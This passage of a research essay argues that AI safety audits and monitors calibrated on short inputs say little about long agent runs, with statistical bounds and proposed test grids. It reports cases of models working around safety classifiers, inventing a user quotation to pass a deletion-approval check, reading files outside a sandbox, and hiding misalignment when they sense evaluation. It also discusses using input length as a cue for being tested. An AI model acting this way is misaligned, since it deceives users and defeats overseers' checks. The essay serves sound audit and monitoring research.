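2. Audits sample mostly short inputs.
3. Developers calibrate their detectors on short inputs too.
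4. So a clean audit doesn't cover long use.

Whether an input is short depends on how people use the model. A conversation of 20 messages is much longer than the 33-token excerpts behind some feature labels, but much shorter than many agents' runs. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives the example of a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that took 30 hours. A job that long doesn't necessarily require a long context, since agents can work in parallel or restart from a summary, but it gives a model far more chances to do something wrong than a chat does.

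The conclusion is about evidence. Long use could be perfectly safe, and a clean audit on short inputs still wouldn't show it.

### Changes in conduct and changes in competence

The first premise requires only that some behaviour varies with input length, and the tests of guards and refusals show that some does. But some guards lost far less recall than others, and Gemma's factuality direction reversed on some topics but not others, so an auditor has to measure each property at each length.

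A guard model that gets confused on a long task lets an attack through just as a compromised one would. The common objection that such a model is incompetent, and is not hiding bad conduct, therefore doesn't make an audit on short inputs sufficient. The distinction still matters a great deal for choosing a remedy, and the summary of "The Hot Mess of AI" on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* draws it between models that systematically pursue unintended goals and models that take nonsensical actions.

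A better objection is that a model needs skill to cause harm in a long task, and models also become less capable as inputs get longer. Grok 4 Fast's results fit this objection, since it had also stopped completing harmless tasks. But gpt-oss-20b could still infer harmless aims from long texts, and inferring a harmful aim takes the same skill. The objection also gets weaker as models get better at long tasks.

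Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, breaks down a related behaviour by episode length. During reinforcement learning, another model flagged episodes in which Mythos reasoned about a grader that the prompt hadn't mentioned. The two factors with a significant effect on the rate were episode length and whether the task was agentic coding. At the start of this training, Mythos did this in most of the long agentic coding episodes.

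Some of that effect may arise only because a longer episode has more chances for a stray mention of a grader, even if the model is no more likely to make one at any given step. The rater gives one verdict for the whole episode, and Anthropic's printed example contains just two such mentions.

### What audits cover now

For the same system card, Anthropic generated tens of thousands of targeted test transcripts, and experts read hundreds by hand. The company acknowledges that its automated behavioural audit, in which a program runs many test scenarios, had "relatively thin coverage" of tasks with very long trajectories. So the second premise holds for at least one major audit, by the developer's own account. According to the section list in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the November card for the next version again includes an automated audit, as well as tests by the UK's AI Security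 Institute (AISI).

Anthropic also publishes Petri, an auditing tool it used for external comparisons in an earlier system card. Anthropic reports that version 2.0 added 70 scenarios, along with measures to make tests look more realistic. More scenarios cover more kinds of situation, but they cover long contexts only if the auditor lets them run long.

The best reply to the second premise is that developers don't rely on the audit alone. Anthropic also monitors its staff's use of the model, including any long sessions. This monitoring found Fable 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of completions. In one case, the model made up a quotation from the user to get past a check that required the user's approval for a deletion.

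Monitoring real use covers work that invented scenarios can't fully imitate, but it starts only once people are using the model, and it finds only what the monitor can detect. Outside testers add another check. One partner saw Fable 5.1 read files outside its sandbox in one of thousands of trials, then found that the previous version had done the same. Anthropic notes that external evaluators caught this and other recent incidents that its internal evaluations missed.

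Outsiders could judge coverage better if developers published the lengths of their test transcripts. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares system cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for transparency and verifiability, and a table of transcripts by length would help with that kind of review.

### Which monitors have been tried on long runs

The third premise is true of only some detectors. Google chose thresholds for its Gemini probes using short prompts but also tested them on very long ones, and Reflection AI trained its Iris probe on long agent runs.

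Anthropic reports results for its prompt-injection probes by type of task. In coding environments, the probes cut the success rate of the stronger of two automated attackers against Fable 5.1 from 56.87% of attempts to 12.80%. In computer-use tests, the attack success rate was 0.07% with or without the probes. These figures don't show how results vary with input length, because coding and computer use differ in many other ways. An older model also answered many of the coding requests after a safety classifier stepped in.

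Developers may soon depend more on monitors that read activations. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team expects a model's written reasoning to become a poorer guide to what it is doing. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

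*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool of this kind. One model turns an activation into a description, a second turns the description back into an activation, and training rewards the pair for an accurate reconstruction. As with an SAE, good results on activations from short texts wouldn't guarantee good descriptions of activations from half a million tokens into a run. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns more generally that the efficacy and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

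### What zero failures can show

Suppose an audit draws 1,000 short transcripts at random from short use and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 3/1000 = 0.3%

This bound applies only to short use. If a share s of all use is longer than anything in the audit, the data allow any failure rate there, up to 100%:

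highest overall rate = (1 − s) × 0.3% + s × 100%

| Share of use longer than anything tested | Highest overall rate, 1,000 clean short transcripts | Highest overall rate, 100,000 clean short transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| 4% | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| 10% | 10.3% | 10.0% |

If an audit covers only short inputs and 4% of use involves long ones, collecting a hundred times more short transcripts barely lowers the upper bound on the overall failure rate. Adding 300 long transcripts with no failures lowers it from 4.3% to about 0.4%, even after widening the separate bounds for short and long inputs so that both hold together with 95% confidence.

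The 4.3% figure is a worst case rather than an estimate, because it is based on the assumption that every long conversation fails. Knowledge of how models work makes that implausible, and it's reasonable to use that knowledge. But any confidence about long conversations then comes from that knowledge and not from the 1,000 transcripts.

The share of long use also depends on whether one counts conversations or tokens. If 96 conversations have 2,000 tokens each and four have 200,000, the long ones are 4% of conversations but 81% of tokens. For an agent that can do damage at any step, the share of tokens is probably more relevant.

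The conclusion can hold even if the first premise is false. Suppose an agent has the same small chance of failure at every step, however long it has been running, and the 1,000 clean transcripts have ten steps each. That makes 10,000 clean steps, which bounds the failure rate at 0.03% per step. A run of 1,000 steps could still fail 26% of the time, because it has 100 times as many chances to fail as a ten-step transcript.

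### Repeated attempts and missed failures

The 3/n rule assumes independent transcripts, but audits often run the same scenario many times. Anthropic's browser test has 110 scenarios with ten attacks on each, and none of the 1,100 attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 with its strongest safeguards on. If the attacks are independent, that bounds the success rate for such attacks at 0.27%. If all ten attacks in a scenario always turn out the same way, there are only 110 independent observations, and the bound is 2.7%.

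The results without safeguards suggest that repeated attempts at the same scenario are only partly independent. The 29 successful attempts came from ten scenarios, whereas independent successes at that rate would have been spread over about 26. This dependence is a particular problem for audits of long runs, because a team may build a few expensive long environments and run each one hundreds of times.

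A detector that misses failures weakens the bound further. Suppose a guard model screens 300 transcripts, and review finds no harmful ones among those it flags. The rate of harm that the guard would catch is then below 1%. Dividing by the guard's recall gives the bound on all harm. Chen and colleagues measured an average recall of 76% for guards on 256-word inputs, which gives a bound of 1.3%, and 25% at 32,768 words, which gives 4%. An auditor who applied the short-input recall to the long inputs would therefore report a bound about a third of what it should be.

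Behavioural testing cannot reliably detect very rare behaviour, whatever the length of the inputs. To have a 95% chance of seeing something that happens in one transcript out of 100,000, an auditor needs about 300,000 transcripts. Anthropic regards this as an inherent limit of behavioural testing, and that seems right. More testing can, however, fix thin coverage of long runs.

### A grid of lengths and depths

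A more informative audit would vary both the length of the input and the depth of the relevant passage. Testing six lengths and five depths, with 300 transcripts for each combination, would take 9,000 transcripts. If a combination produced no failures, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 1%.

That bound holds for one cell considered alone. With 30 cells, about one or two of the bounds could be wrong by chance. For 95% confidence in all 30 together, the auditor can either accept a higher bound of 2.1% per cell or keep the original bound by collecting 637 transcripts per cell, about 19,000 in total.

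Suppose the lengths are 1,000, 4,000, 16,000, 64,000, 256,000 and 1,000,000 tokens. The 9,000 transcripts then contain about 2 billion tokens, three quarters of them in the longest transcripts. At Anthropic's listed price of $8 per million input tokens for Fable 5.2, reading each transcript once would cost about $16,000, which a company that releases frontier models can afford. Agent runs would cost much more, because the model has to produce every step and may reread its growing history at each one.

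An auditor can save money by testing fewer depths at short lengths, where the depths hardly differ. Cutting the grid's longest row would save the most, but it would leave the longest inputs untested, which is the gap the grid was meant to close.

### Behaviour that appears only under some conditions

The changes with length discussed so far are unintended effects of how models and detectors work. Most should be fairly gradual, so a guard that does well at 64,000 and 256,000 tokens will probably do well at 128,000. But a model might also have learned to misbehave only under certain conditions, either because someone trained it to or because it behaves well when it recognises a test. In that case, good results at two lengths are much weaker evidence about the lengths between them, since the misbehaviour may depend on something the tests never contain.

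There is good evidence that test conditions can produce a clean result. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Google DeepMind's interpretability team, 2025) recounts that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed misalignment in 0% of Anthropic's existing tests, but in about 8% after researchers subtracted a steering vector to partly suppress the model's awareness of being evaluated. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes believed it was being tested but did not say so.

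This shows that behaviour can depend on whether a model recognises a test, but not that any model withholds a behaviour until the context is long. However, if audits are always short and real work is often long, a model could use length as one more clue to whether it is being tested.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats "pervasive" and "context-dependent" misalignment separately. It considers severe, unknown pervasive misalignment very unlikely, partly because of the results of its alignment assessment. For context-dependent misalignment, it argues that the expected harm is low and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe, but lists as a limitation that such misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than expected. Treating the two separately seems right, because an audit on short inputs is good evidence against misbehaviour that would appear everywhere, while the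 case against context-dependent misalignment has to rest largely on other grounds.

Testing an audit on deliberately misaligned models could show how much it would catch. Anthropic ran such a test on models trained to sabotage the company overtly, and reports that its pre-deployment audit can catch such a model. Overt sabotage is the easy case, so the result can't be extended to a model that behaves well in most contexts.

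### Checks that would help

A team could test a detector on held-out positions by fitting it on transcripts of 1,000, 16,000 and 256,000 tokens and testing it on transcripts of 4,000, 64,000 and a million. The first two tests show whether it works between the lengths it was fitted on, and the third shows whether it works beyond them. Passing the first two doesn't establish that it would pass the third. The GPT-2 SAE, for example, failed just past its training length.

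The team would set a separate alarm threshold for each range of lengths, using harmless transcripts in that range and choosing a threshold that, say, 1% of them trigger. With 1,000 transcripts, the threshold would be about the tenth-highest score, and the true false positive rate will be between 0.5% and 1.7%. Ordinary use supplies plenty of long harmless transcripts, but long harmful ones are scarce, so it's much harder to measure how many attacks the new threshold misses. If it still misses many, the problem is probably more than an offset shift.

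Padding an input changes dilution, length and distance at once. In a paired test like Chen and colleagues', the single passage should come at the end of the filler, so that it is as close to the verdict as the nearest copy in the other input.

| Compare | With | Differs mainly in |
|---|---|---|
| the passage alone | copies of the passage filling a long input | length |
| copies filling a long input | filler of the same total length, with the passage last | dilution |
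| filler with the passage last | the same filler with the passage first | distance and order |
| the passage alone | the passage, then filler hidden from attention | distance |

Outside auditors usually can't run the last comparison because it requires access to the model's attention mask. The other three require only submitting text.

Every harmful task in the grid should have a harmless counterpart of the same length and difficulty. If a model stops refusing the harmful task at 256,000 tokens and can no longer do the harmless one either, it has mostly lost competence. The lack of refusals is a much more serious finding if the model still does the harmless task well.
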